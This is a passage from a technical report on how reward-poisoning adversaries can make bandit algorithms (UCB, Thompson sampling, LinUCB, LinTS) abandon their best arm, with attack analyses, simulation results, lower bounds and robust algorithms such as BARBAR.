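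$$\frac{C}{\mu^2}+1$$

times. A corruption of 15 could make it choose the first arm in the example at most 16 times, whatever the horizon.

LinTS has similar protection. It picks the best arm under a single sampled parameter, so it can choose such a target only if the target's sampled value is zero or negative. That becomes less likely as uncorrupted rewards from the target accumulate.

### Why linear regret is still possible

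The third arm in the example is as bad as the first, but the adversary can make this one look best. This check is original to this report and uses the last column of the table. The false parameter $(-0.2,\,0.4)$ keeps the third arm's mean at 1 and lowers the others to 0.4 and 0.6, so the third arm appears best by 0.4. The adversary must lower the first arm's rewards by 0.6 on average and the second arm's by 2.4, but only in the polylogarithmic number of rounds in which LinUCB chooses them. In all other rounds, LinUCB chooses the third arm and incurs a regret of 2 each time.

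The algorithm may therefore still incur linear regret even when one target arm is protected. A merchant who wants a site to recommend one particular product may find that no small corruption of the rewards works, but an adversary who only wants the site to do badly can look for any inferior arm that passes the test.

Such an arm is often easy to find. The parameter $(-0.2,\,0.4)$ is the projection of the true parameter onto the third arm's feature vector. A projection is never longer than the original vector, so it always satisfies the length limit. Under this parameter, an arm's mean depends only on how far its features extend in the target's direction. No arm extends further in the longest arm's direction than the longest arm itself, so the adversary can promote that arm whenever its mean is positive. If all feature vectors have the same length, as they do after normalisation, the adversary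 can promote every arm with a positive mean.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, reached a similar conclusion while studying a different question. They ask when unlucky but uncorrupted initial data can make a learner that never explores choose an inferior arm forever. Their answer uses a "decoy", a false reward function under which an inferior arm is best and keeps its true mean. Apart from the length limit, this is the kind of function an attacker needs.

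They prove, using a finite grid of parameters, that decoys exist for almost all linear bandits whose arms include every vector with entries $\pm1$. For example, if $\theta=(0.5,\,0.3)$, the best arm is $(1,1)$, with mean 0.8, and the runner-up is $(1,-1)$, with mean 0.2. Under the false parameter $(0.1,\,-0.1)$, the runner-up still has mean 0.2, but $(1,1)$ has mean 0.

### What the adversary has to know

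An adversary can apply the test without knowing $\theta$, because the test uses only the target's mean reward. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on LinUCB that first estimates this mean. For about $\sqrt T$ rounds, the adversary replaces all rewards with ones from a made-up parameter that favours the target, while recording the target's true rewards. It then solves the optimisation problem with the estimated mean and switches to rewards from the resulting false parameter. They bound the total corruption at order $T^{3/4}$ up to logarithmic factors, although the proof has the gap discussed earlier. The attack also corrects the target's early rewards with one very large change, which would be impossible if the rewards were clicks.

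In other problems, whether an attack is feasible can depend on what the adversary knows. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that choose a set of basic arms in each round, such as the edges of a route. The paper constructs a problem that an adversary can attack with little corruption if it knows the arms' means in advance, but not if it has to learn them.

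The answer also depends on how the designer describes the arms. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to linear Markov decision processes, in which each choice also affects what the learner faces next. With only one step, the condition reduces to the one for linear bandits. The paper applies the test to features that a neural network learned for three simulated control tasks. Training is random, so the same task could pass the test with one set of features and fail it with another.

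Attacks achieved the adversary's goal in 97% to 100% of cases where the test predicted success, and missed it in 88% to 93% of cases where the test predicted failure. This suggests that the test is useful even when the linear model is only approximate. However, a prediction that attacks will fail applies to the chosen features and does not guarantee that the task itself is safe.

### When the contexts keep changing

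So far each arm has had the same features in every round. On a news site, the features change with each visitor, so even a learner that keeps choosing the wrong arm sees rewards for many different feature vectors. If these vectors cover all directions, the uncorrupted rewards eventually determine the whole parameter.

Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) proved a result of this kind for a greedy rule in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, which also introduced the algorithm Robust Phased Elimination. The rule fits $\theta$ by least squares and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward. It has no exploration margin, does not sample parameters at random and is not given the corruption budget.

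In their model, an arm's features in a given round are $a=m+\xi$, where $m$ can be any vector of length at most 1 and $\xi$ is a small random perturbation. The perturbation is diverse, with parameters $r$ and $\lambda_0>0$, if

$$\lambda_{\min}\!\left(\mathbb E\!\left[aa^\top\,\middle|\,\hat\theta^\top\xi\ge \hat b\right]\right)\ge\lambda_0$$

for every $m$, every $\hat\theta$ and every threshold $\hat b\le r\|\hat\theta\|$. Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, which measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least. The condition $\hat\theta^\top\xi\ge\hat b$ represents selection, since the greedy rule tends to choose an arm when the perturbation makes it look good. Diversity thus means that the features of chosen arms still vary in every direction.

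Under this condition, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\sum_s x_sx_s^\top$ is at least $\lambda_0t/16$ after an initial period. Corruption of total size $C$ can shift the least-squares estimate by at most $C$ divided by that eigenvalue, which is $16C/(\lambda_0t)$. The greedy rule's loss in a round is at most twice its estimation error, and summing $1/t$ over all rounds gives a logarithm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is therefore of order

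$$\frac{1}{\lambda_0}\left(\sqrt{dT\log\frac{dT}{\delta}}+C\log T\right).$$

This holds against a strong adversary. For a fixed $\lambda_0$, regret is sub-linear for any corruption budget well below $T/\log T$, and a logarithmic budget adds only about $\log^2T$ to the regret.

When contexts are diverse, the greedy rule corrects its estimate of every arm no matter which arm it chooses, so it recovers after an attack, unlike UCB in the two-arm example.

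Bogunovic and colleagues prove this only for the greedy rule. The same reasoning should apply to LinTS, because LinTS is greedy with respect to its sampled parameter and the diversity condition covers every $\hat\theta$. The reasoning does not directly apply to LinUCB, whose margin is not linear in the features.

Slivkins and colleagues explain why diversity helps. Suppose each arm's possible feature vectors span the whole space and vary independently of the other arms' features. The vectors the learner chooses then also span the space, whatever rule it uses to choose arms, so only one parameter fits their mean rewards. No decoy can exist, even if the features vary only very slightly. However, Slivkins and colleagues assume uncorrupted rewards, and the amount of variation still affects how quickly a learner recovers.

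Ding and colleagues object that the diversity condition rarely holds. A learner sees rewards only for the arms it chooses, so their features are a biased sample, and if $\lambda_0=0$ the regret bound is meaningless. The definition already accounts for selection, so the bias alone does not invalidate the result. The objection is stronger when some features do not vary. For example, a designer may include a feature that is 1 for one article and 0 for all others. Choosing the other articles gives no information about that feature's coefficient, so $\lambda_0$ is zero. Slivkins and colleagues construct decoys for a similar case, in which the best arm has a feature that no other arm shares.

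In separate-parameter models, including the one Garcelon and colleagues attack, each arm's features are zero outside its own block. These models therefore fail the condition for the same reason, no matter how much the visitors differ.

Even when $\lambda_0$ is positive, the guarantee may be useful only over a very long horizon. With $d=2$, $\delta=0.01$ and 50,000 rounds, the constants in Bogunovic and colleagues' proof give a regret bound above 300,000 even without corruption, although regret cannot exceed 100,000. If $\lambda_0=0.1$, the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after nearly 20 million rounds.

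## What simulated attacks show

Several groups have simulated attacks on bandit algorithms and plotted the results. An operator would have to spot the same failure in a log, which records each round's chosen arm and reward and may also record each arm's average and index. The table shows such a log for the two-arm example with means of 0.9 and 0.8, under the attack by Xu and colleagues that corrupts only the first 100 rounds. The entries were calculated for this report using expected values, as before.

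| Round | Tries of the better arm | Better arm's index | Worse arm's average | Worse arm's index | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 17 | 0.798 | 0 | 0.798 | 2 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.798 | 0.795 | 1.156 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.905 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 17 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.833 | 998 |
| 50,000 | 17 | 0.798 | 0.800 | 0.815 | 4,998 |

After round 100, the log looks normal. UCB has settled on one arm, its estimate for that arm is accurate, and the recorded reward stays at about 0.8 per round. UCB has stopped pulling the better arm, but it would also rarely pull a truly inferior one. Regret grows linearly, by 0.1 per round, but it can't be calculated from the log because it depends on the better arm's true mean. In a Thompson sampling log, the corresponding sign is that the better arm's probability of selection drops to almost zero and stays there.

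This attack leaves traces in the first 100 rounds, when the worse arm's reward is 0 for a while and then 1 every time. Other attacks are harder to detect. Garcelon and colleagues note that a learner without prior knowledge of the arms could hardly detect their main attack, because the altered rewards follow a fixed distribution. They add that very low rewards are normal in advertising. For attacks that drift over time, they suggest comparing each arm's new rewards with its older ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a test could expose their two-stage attack, because the reward distribution changes when the second stage begins.

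### A hundred corrupted rounds out of 50,000

Xu and colleagues attacked UCB, Thompson sampling with Beta distributions, and ε-greedy. They used the phases of 34 and 66 corrupted rounds described earlier against the first two, and two phases of 150 rounds against ε-greedy. In the plots, UCB and Thompson sampling almost never choose the better arm after the opening phase, and ε-greedy chooses it only when it explores at random. Without corruption, all three almost always choose the better arm.

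Xu's (2021) thesis, *Adversarial Attack and Robust Learning in Multi-Arm Bandit Problems*, reports the same UCB experiment and explains the long final phase more clearly. The worse arm's index approaches that arm's true mean but never falls below the better arm's index, so UCB never selects the better arm again.

The 34 opening rounds give each arm seventeen zeros, which is exactly the calculated threshold, and the two indices end only 0.017 apart. If the rewards are clicks, however, the noise in the worse arm's average is only about 0.002 by then, so the attack is safer than the small difference suggests. (Xu and colleagues write that both indices fall close to zero in the opening phase, but under their printed rule only the averages do.)

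The adversary corrupts rewards more because it acts without seeing the learner's choices. The changes that reach UCB total about 42 on average, compared with 15.3 for an adversary who lowers only the better arm's rewards.

The same attack is much stronger than necessary against Thompson sampling. After seventeen zeros, the chance that the better arm's draw exceeds 0.8 is $0.2^{18}$, or about 1 in 4 trillion per round. ε-greedy recovers more easily, because random exploration keeps producing uncorrupted rewards from the better arm. If that arm gets 75 zeros in the opening phase, about 600 uncorrupted rewards bring its average back above 0.8. The attack can therefore last for all 50,000 rounds only if ε-greedy explores in less than about 2.4% of them.

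High mean rewards also make the attack look more damaging than it would be on a news site. In the earlier example, two articles have click-through rates of 5% and 4%, and the site has a million visitors. The better article's average can fall by at most 0.05, so UCB with the same index would abandon it only after about 8,600 displays without a click. The adversary would have to suppress about 430 real clicks during those displays. Regret would rise from about 700 clicks to 9,900, a fourteenfold increase instead of a fiftyfold one.

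### How the corruption adds up

Jun and colleagues simulated an adversary who could change rewards by any amount in a two-armed bandit with Gaussian rewards. They ran 1,000 trials of 100,000 rounds each against ε-greedy with exploration rate $1/t$. Total corruption grew in proportion to $\log t$, and faster when the gap between the arms was larger. When the gap and the noise scale were both 0.1, ε-greedy chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

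The attack on UCB was simulated in 100 trials of ten million rounds each. The adversary makes a large change to the rewards near the start, and the total change then grows slowly. In one comparison, UCB chose the worse arm in all but two of the ten million rounds under attack, but only 156 times without the attack.

This adversary leaves each arm's first reward alone, so it must have corrupted only one reward in that run. If the gap and the noise scale were again 0.1, the abandonment condition requires a change of at least about 1.9, or nineteen times the noise scale. An operator who checks for implausible rewards would notice a change that large, and the adversary could not make it if the rewards were clicks or star ratings.

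### LinUCB and LinTS

Garcelon and colleagues tested linear algorithms with a separate parameter for each arm. They generated 40 random problems with 10 arms and 30 features, and ran each algorithm for a million rounds on each problem. They also built one problem from Jester's ratings of 40 jokes by about 19,000 users, and another from MovieLens's ratings of 3,794 films by about 162,500 users.

The table gives the share of rounds in which LinUCB and LinTS chose the target arm. The fixed attack gives all other arms a mean reward of zero. The drifting attack subtracts an amount that depends on the adversary's current confidence bounds.

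| Algorithm | Attack on rewards | Random problems | Jester | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | none | 8.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| LinUCB | fixed | 99.6% | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| LinUCB | drifting | 99.6% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| LinTS | none | 9.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| LinTS | fixed | 97.8% | 78.5% | 84.6% |
| LinTS | drifting | 99.9% | 97.7% | 99.0% |

The attacked algorithms incurred linear true regret. The attacks also worked on ε-greedy, which chose the target in more than 99.9% of rounds, and on EXP4, which chose it in more than 93%.

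The lowest share in the table is 78.5%, for LinTS under the fixed attack on Jester (the paper's text says "more than 77.0%"). Random sampling does not seem to fully explain this, since LinTS chose the target more often than LinUCB under the drifting attack. Some users probably dislike the target joke, so its mean reward for them is close to zero. The fixed attack gives every other joke a mean of zero, so the target has little advantage for those users. The drifting attack can subtract up to 1 while the adversary is still unsure of an arm's mean, which can push the other jokes' apparent rewards below zero and increase the target's advantage.

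In these experiments, LinTS used the multiplier $v = \tfrac12\sigma\sqrt{d\ln(t/\delta)}$, which was a sixth of the theoretical value at the end of the run. Since the critical budget grows with $v^2$, LinTS with the theoretical value should tolerate up to about 36 times as much corruption.

These experiments do not show that a logarithmic amount of corruption is enough. On the random problems, the fixed attack replaced about 4,400 of LinUCB's million rewards. On Jester, it replaced about 138,000 for LinUCB and 215,000 for LinTS. By comparison, the natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and the square of that logarithm is 191. The theory allows large factors for the number of arms and features, so these totals do not contradict it, but changing a fifth of all rewards, as the attack on LinTS did, is not a small amount of corruption.

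Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of LinUCB with a shared parameter, using 30 arms with 10 features each and 10 runs of 10,000 rounds. One attacker knew the true parameter, and the other had to estimate the target arm's mean reward first. In both cases, the number of times LinUCB chose the target arm grew linearly while the total corruption grew sublinearly. The second attacker used more corruption, mostly in its first stage, when it changed rewards by an almost constant amount every round.

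Before each run, Wang and colleagues drew new problems until one passed their test for a false parameter. The results therefore show that the attack works when the geometry allows it, but not how often the geometry allows it. Their arms all had length 1, so any target with a positive mean would have passed.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) tested standard bandit algorithms against attackers trained by reinforcement learning to lower the learner's true reward. The attackers could alter each observation only with a fixed probability. Total corruption therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, so the experiment does not test a logarithmic budget.

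### When the attacker alters features instead

LinTS resisted more clearly when Garcelon and colleagues altered the visitors' features instead of the rewards. The adversary wanted the learner to choose from a target set containing 30% of the arms. On a synthetic problem, the attack raised the share of rounds in which LinUCB chose a target from 28.91% to 98.55%, but raised LinTS's share only from 27.2% to 30.93%. Garcelon and colleagues suspect that LinTS sometimes chose a target at random while the features were altered, which corrupted its data on the target as well.

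LinTS still had linear regret on that problem, even though the adversary failed to promote its targets. The total corruption also grew linearly. On Jester and MovieLens, the same attack made LinTS choose the targets in more than 97% of rounds.

*Learning to Attack* (2026) reports a similar effect for algorithms that predict rewards with neural networks. Over 5,000 rounds on data from Yelp, MovieLens and Disin, its attack on features had a success rate of 66.0% against a neural version of Thompson sampling. The paper attributes this comparatively low rate to random arm choice, which makes any single alteration less reliable. We can't infer much about corrupted rewards from either result, because an adversary who alters features must act before knowing which arm the algorithm will choose.

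### Fake ratings

Most of these experiments let the adversary overwrite real feedback. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, argue this is unrealistic. A restaurant owner cannot rewrite the ratings of thousands of customers, but can register fake accounts and post bad reviews of competitors. In the paper's model, the adversary adds false records to the learner's history, each with a permitted rating, and the learner treats them as real. The adversary can add a record for any arm at any time, even if the learner has not just chosen that arm.

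One simulation ran UCB on ten films, with like-or-dislike ratings derived from MovieLens and the least popular film as the target. The adversary waited until UCB had shown a non-target film 346 times, then added enough zero ratings to push that film's average well below the target's. After a million records, UCB had chosen the target in 99.68% of rounds, averaged over 20 runs. Nearly all the other rounds came from the waiting, since showing each of the nine other films 346 times takes up 0.31% of a million. The result was the same when the adversary could add at most ten fake ratings per film at once and had to pause between batches.

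The attack's success depended on when the fake ratings arrived. When Zeng and colleagues added the same ratings at random times, UCB chose the target in only 0.02% of rounds. A popular film soon collects thousands of honest ratings, after which a few hundred fake zeros barely change its average. The same zeros can make UCB stop choosing the film if they arrive while it still has few ratings.

The attack's formula implies at least about 150 fake ratings for each of the nine films, or more than 1,300 in total, which is small compared with the million records but not trivial. The simulated learner accepted all of them, whereas a real site might filter suspicious accounts or audit its ratings.

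### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these papers reports an attack on a deployed bandit algorithm. Xu and colleagues cite click fraud in online advertising and fake reviews on recommendation sites, and Garcelon and colleagues mention sellers who want to thwart a competitor's advertising campaign. These examples show that people have reasons to falsify feedback and sometimes do so, but not that this has made a bandit algorithm abandon its best arm.

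How an attacker would get access is also unclear. Jun and colleagues note that large systems choose arms, record rewards and update the algorithm in separate modules, and that someone could alter the data as it passes between them. Garcelon and colleagues consider this hardly feasible because authentication and encryption generally protect these channels. An attacker using fake accounts wouldn't need to intercept data, but would have less control over individual rewards.

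The simulated attackers also know a lot. In the basic version of Xu and colleagues' attack, the attacker sets the length of each phase using the horizon, the algorithm and the target's mean reward. Wang and colleagues' attacker knows all the feature vectors. The fixed attack by Garcelon and colleagues requires much less knowledge, since the attacker doesn't need to know the algorithm.

The rating datasets make the rewards more realistic, but the experiments are still simulations. In the MovieLens problem of Garcelon and colleagues, the reward is the product of fitted user and film features plus simulated noise, so the linear model is correct by construction. No real user reacts to the recommendations.

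A deployed system may also receive feedback that these simulations leave out. Zeng and colleagues point out that honest ratings can arrive for an arm the algorithm has stopped choosing. On a restaurant site, for example, customers rate places they found on their own. If such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the adversary may need corruption proportional to $T$ to keep the arm's average low. The simulations fit advertising systems better, because these usually get no feedback on an ad they do not show.

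The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the failure does not happen, because an attacked system can have stable rewards and accurate estimates for the arm it keeps choosing. Its operator would discover the loss only by trying the abandoned arm again or comparing its recorded rewards with data from another source.

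## How much of the failure no algorithm can avoid

The simulated attacks also worked against ε-greedy and EXP4, which use neither confidence bounds nor posterior sampling, so part of the failure must have a more general cause. When arms share no features, a strong adversary can cause linear regret in any algorithm that does well on uncorrupted rewards. The better the algorithm does without corruption, the less corruption the adversary needs.

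### Two worlds the learner cannot tell apart

Two problems, A and B, each have two unrelated arms, and arm 2 is the same in both. Arm 1 is better than arm 2 by Δ in problem A and worse by ε in problem B.

Suppose the learner is in world A. Each time it chooses arm 1, a strong adversary lowers the reward by Δ+ε on average, so the learner sees the rewards of world B. (If the rewards are clicks, the adversary deletes each click on arm 1 with a fixed probability.) The learner then chooses as it would in world B, where arm 2 is best.

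Let $N$ be the expected number of times the learner chooses arm 1 in world B. Each of these choices costs ε there, so the clean regret is $R_B=\varepsilon N$. In world A, the adversary needs an expected total corruption of

$$(\Delta+\varepsilon)N=\frac{\Delta+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,R_B,$$

and the learner's true regret is $\Delta(T-N)$. If $R_B$ is sub-linear, that true regret is linear. An adversary with a strict budget can set aside twice the expected amount. By Markov's inequality this is enough at least half the time, so the expected regret is still linear.

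In the example with means of 0.9 and 0.8, suppose arm 1 always gives zero reward in world B. UCB tries it seventeen times, so its clean regret is 13.6. Multiplying by 0.9/0.8 gives 15.3, the corruption found earlier. The adversary needs more corruption if world B is less extreme. If arm 1 has mean 0.7 there, UCB's clean regret is 82 and the adversary needs about 164 in corruption.

Jun and colleagues use the same construction in their attack for an adversary who knows the arms' mean rewards. The construction does not depend on how the learner chooses arms. Any algorithm whose clean regret in world B is of order $\log T$ therefore has linear regret in world A after corruption of order $\log T$, whether or not it uses optimism or posterior sampling.

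The logarithm reflects how much evidence a learner needs before it can safely give up on an arm. An uncorrupted arm with a click rate of 0.9 produces $n$ zeros in a row with probability $10^{-n}$. A learner that gave up after $n$ zeros would then lose 0.1 in almost every round, which adds about $0.1\,T\cdot10^{-n}$ to its expected regret. To keep this small, $n$ has to grow like $\log T$ but need not grow faster. Over 50,000 rounds, giving up after five zeros adds only 0.05 to the expected regret. An adversary can forge each zero in such a run by removing at most one click.

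### What it costs to tolerate more

If an algorithm keeps its regret sub-linear against every budget of order $\log T$, however large the constant, its clean regret in world B must grow faster than $\log T$. Otherwise, a budget of order $\log T$ would be enough for the attack. World B can be almost any problem with two unrelated arms, as long as arm 1's true mean could be higher than arm 2's. The algorithm therefore cannot achieve logarithmic regret even on easy problems, such as one in which the worse arm's reward is always zero.

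Tolerating small corruption can add as little as one logarithmic factor to the regret. For example, UCB could use a radius of $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt{\log T}$. It would then tolerate every corruption budget of order $\log T$ when no change exceeds 1, by the earlier bound of $\sqrt C$ on the bias. In the 50,000-round example, the adversary would need 183 zeros instead of 17, for a total corruption of 165, but UCB's regret with honest rewards would rise from 82 to about 510.

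LinTS with Agrawal and Goyal's variance makes a similar trade-off. According to the earlier sketch, it tolerates corruption budgets of order $\log^2T$ with a small enough constant, so its clean regret must be at least of order $\log^2T$ when the arms are perpendicular.

The critical budget can thus be larger than $\log T$, but a strong adversary can always succeed with a budget of the same order as the clean regret. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extends the attack to problems where rewards change arbitrarily over time. With sub-linear corruption, its adversary can make any algorithm with sub-linear regret choose a target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The paper also proves that an adversary who does not know the algorithm cannot do better in order of magnitude.

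### Lower bounds when the learner knows the budget

Some regret is unavoidable even if the learner knows $C$ and the adversary is weak. In a proof by Gupta and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of the first $2C$ rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2. These rounds give the learner no information about which arm is better, so its expected regret is about $C$ in at least one of the two possible cases. A logarithmic budget can therefore cause logarithmic regret for any algorithm, which is far less than linear regret.

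A strong adversary can do more damage with the same budget if there are many arms. Bogunovic and colleagues consider $d$ perpendicular arms, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. The adversary replaces the good arm's reward with 0 each time the learner chooses it, until the budget $C$ runs out. After about $Cd/2$ rounds, at least half of the arms have been chosen fewer than $C$ times, and any of them could be the good one. If the good arm is among them, the learner has lost about $Cd/2$ in reward. With ten arms and a budget of 15, the loss is about 75.

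A weak adversary facing a learner that draws its arms at random has to include the change to the good arm in its plan for every round, so a budget of $C$ lasts only about $C$ rounds.

For unrelated arms, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, restate the bound as order $KC$ and show that it is nearly tight. An elimination algorithm that knows the budget has regret of order

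$$\sum_{i}\frac{\log T}{\Delta_i}+KC$$

against a strong adversary, where the sum runs over the inferior arms. A learner that knows its budget is logarithmic can therefore keep its regret logarithmic. This does not contradict the two-world argument. Such a learner has to explore enough to allow for the corruption even when there is none, so its regret with honest rewards also includes a term that grows with $C$.

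### Lower bounds when the learner does not know it

If the learner does not know the corruption budget $C$, its clean regret limits the corruption it can tolerate. Bogunovic and colleagues prove this for two arms, using a gap of 1/8 in both worlds. An algorithm that guarantees clean regret of at most $\bar R$, with $\bar R\le T/16$, has linear regret when $C=2\bar R$. The factor of 2 comes from setting $\varepsilon=\Delta$ in $(\Delta+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$.

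Their printed proof has a small flaw. It gives the second arm different feature vectors in the two worlds, but a learner in a linear bandit can see the features, so it could tell the worlds apart. He et al. avoid this by keeping the features the same in both worlds and changing θ.

He et al. also extend the argument to $d$ perpendicular arms. In their world B, one arm is best and the other $d-1$ are equally bad. If the algorithm's clean regret is at most $\bar R$, it tries the bad arms at most $8\bar R$ times in total on average, so it tries at least one of them at most $8\bar R/(d-1)$ times on average. The adversary picks a world A in which this neglected arm is the best. Corruption of order $\bar R/d$ is then enough to cause linear regret.

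The theorem gives a critical budget of order $\sqrt T$ because $\bar R$ must bound the regret on every honest problem and so cannot be smaller than about $d\sqrt T$. Smaller budgets can still make LinUCB fail, because the proof uses only the clean regret in world B, where the gap is fixed. LinUCB's regret there is polylogarithmic, so a polylogarithmic budget is enough.

CW-OFUL, the algorithm of He et al., has regret of order $d\sqrt T$ for any corruption budget up to $\sqrt T$, even when the budget is unknown. By the same reasoning, it must have clean regret of about that order even in the easy world B. He et al. note that an algorithm with larger clean regret, such as $T^{0.75}$, might tolerate more corruption. This is possible with CW-OFUL, which can be set to tolerate a budget $\bar C$ above $\sqrt T$, but its clean regret then rises to order $d\bar C$.

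Wang, Liu and colleagues express the trade-off in exponents. Suppose that an algorithm's regret is at most of order $T^\alpha+C^\beta$ for every budget, with α between ½ and 1. Its clean regret is then of order $T^\alpha$, so corruption of the same order can cause linear regret. The bound must allow for this, so $T^{\alpha\beta}$ must be at least of order $T$, which requires

$$\beta\ge\frac1\alpha .$$

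For $\alpha=\tfrac12$ the corruption term is at least $C^2$, and for $\alpha=\tfrac34$ it is at least $C^{4/3}$. Both bounds become linear in $T$ when $C$ reaches $T^\alpha$. For bounds of the form $T^\alpha C^\beta$, the same argument gives $\beta\ge1/\alpha-1$. Wang, Liu and colleagues also describe an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{KT}+KC^2$ up to logarithmic factors, which matches the $\alpha=\tfrac12$ case in $T$ and $C$.

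No algorithm can guarantee regret of order $\operatorname{polylog}(T)+C^\alpha$, for any constant α, against a strong adversary with an unknown budget. An algorithm with this guarantee would have polylogarithmic regret without corruption, so the adversary could make its regret linear with a polylogarithmic amount of corruption. This contradicts the guarantee, which would still be polylogarithmic at that level of corruption.

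### When there is no world B

All of these proofs use arms that share no parameter. When arms do share one, the two-world argument requires a false parameter of the kind described earlier for world B. No such parameter exists for arms $x$ and $2x$ with positive means, so the argument does not apply to them.

Diverse contexts similarly remove the need for the $C^2$ term that unrelated arms require. With them, the regret of Bogunovic and colleagues' greedy rule has a corruption term of only $C\log T$, even though the rule does not know the budget. Regret of order $C$ is still unavoidable, because an adversary can hide all information about θ for the first $C$ rounds.

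### What random choices achieve against a weak adversary

The two-world attack needs little corruption because the adversary alters rewards only when the learner chooses arm 1. If the learner keeps drawing arm 1 at random, a weak adversary must corrupt that arm's reward by $\Delta+\varepsilon$ in every round to keep the two worlds indistinguishable, so the total corruption is proportional to $T$.

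Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARBAR ("Bad Arms get Recourse"), takes advantage of this. It divides the run into epochs of rapidly increasing length and never discards an arm. In each epoch it works as follows:

1. It takes the estimated gap $\hat\Delta_i$ of each arm from the previous epoch and sets a target of $n_i=\lambda/\hat\Delta_i^2$ tries, where λ is here a large constant times a logarithm. In the first epoch, every estimated gap is 1.
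2. For $M=\sum_i n_i$ rounds, it draws arm $i$ with probability $n_i/M$.
3. It estimates each arm's mean from this epoch's rewards alone and computes new gaps. In epoch $m$, no new gap estimate can fall below $2^{-m}$.

Suppose that a weak adversary plans changes to arm $i$ that total $C_m$ over the epoch. The algorithm draws the arm in a share $n_i/M$ of the rounds, so on average it sees only $n_iC_m/M$ of the corruption. Dividing by the $n_i$ tries gives a shift of about

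$$\frac{C_m}{M}$$

in the arm's average. The number of tries has cancelled, so a rarely tried arm is no easier to discredit than a popular one. Against UCB, the shift is $C/N$, where $N$ is the number of times UCB has tried the arm, and an early attack keeps $N$ small.

BARBAR's expected regret is at most of order

$$K\,\mathbb E[C]+\sum_i\frac{\log^2(KT)}{\Delta_i},$$

although it does not know $C$. A logarithmic budget therefore leaves its regret at order $\log^2T$.

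This protection does not help UCB, because its choices are predictable. Thompson sampling chooses at random, but its chance of trying an arm that looks bad falls towards zero, so Xu and colleagues' attack only has to corrupt the opening rounds. BARBAR avoids this because it tries even the worst-looking arm about λ times in every epoch and ignores rewards from before the previous epoch.

A weak adversary can make UCB and Thompson sampling fail by corrupting far fewer than $T$ rounds. Wang, Liu and colleagues overlook this when they write that a weak adversary would have to corrupt the best arm's reward in all $T$ rounds to have the same effect as a strong one. Their claim is roughly true for algorithms such as BARBAR.

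BARBAR's guarantee is less attractive at ordinary horizons. With two arms, $\delta=0.01$ and 50,000 rounds, its published constants make λ about 10,400. In the example with means of 0.9 and 0.8, the first epoch lasts about 20,700 rounds and the second would last 83,000. BARBAR draws both arms with equal probability in both epochs, so its regret over the 50,000 rounds is 2,500. Xu and colleagues' attack on the first 100 rounds would shift its estimates by less than 0.01, but UCB without an attack has a regret of only 82. BARBAR would not favour the better arm until nearly two million rounds had passed. The constants were chosen for the proof, and smaller ones may work in practice.

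A strong adversary can force linear regret on BARBAR too, by corrupting the better arm's reward only when the algorithm draws that arm. Since BARBAR's regret without corruption is polylogarithmic, the two-world argument shows that a polylogarithmic corruption budget is enough.

The table compares what is possible for unrelated arms with a fixed gap when the corruption budget is of order $\log T$. UCB uses its usual confidence radius, and "linear" applies when the constant in the budget is large enough.

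| Adversary | Does the learner know the budget? | Regret that some algorithm guarantees | UCB's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | no | order $\log^2T$ (Gupta and colleagues) | linear |
| strong | yes | order $\log T$ (Wang, Liu and colleagues) | linear |
| strong | no | order $\log^2T$, from UCB with radius $\log T$; impossible with clean regret of order $\log T$ | linear |

### The position for linear bandits

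Linear regret after a small corruption is not inevitable in linear bandits either. As Bogunovic and colleagues report, Li, Lou and Shan's 2019 algorithm has regret of order

$$\frac{Cd^2\log T}{\Delta}+\frac{d^5\log T}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{d\log T}{\Delta}$$

against a weak adversary when the arms form a polytope. For fixed $d$ and Δ, a logarithmic budget again leads to regret of order $\log^2T$.

If the learner knows the budget, the best possible regret differs by only a modest factor between the two adversaries. Liu et al. found that it is of order $d\sqrt T+dC$ against a strong adversary and $d\sqrt T+\sqrt d\,C_\infty$ against a weak one, up to logarithmic factors. The difference is much larger if the budget is unknown. He et al. describe combining CW-OFUL with an existing method for unknown budgets, which gives regret of order $d\sqrt T+dC_\infty$ against a weak adversary. No algorithm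 can achieve a bound of this form against a strong adversary when the arms are perpendicular, because any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt T$ without corruption must have a corruption term of at least $C^2$.

In October 2026, Di and Gu extended these results to rewards that change over time. They proved that a learner that knows the budget can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{dT\log K}+dC$ against a strong adversary, even if an opponent also picks a new θ in every round. The corruption term matches the lower bound of order $dC$. For infinite arm sets they obtain $d\sqrt T+dC$, but their method needs a number of arms that grows exponentially with $d$, so it is impractical in high dimensions.

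In November, Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, studied algorithms that do not know in advance whether rewards are honest, corrupted or wholly adversarial. For a finite set of arms, their algorithm has regret of order

$$c^*\log K\log T+J\sqrt C,$$

plus a term that does not depend on $T$ or $C$. Here $c^*$ measures the lowest regret at which a learner can gather enough information to identify the best arm, and $J$ depends on $d$, $K$ and the smallest gap.

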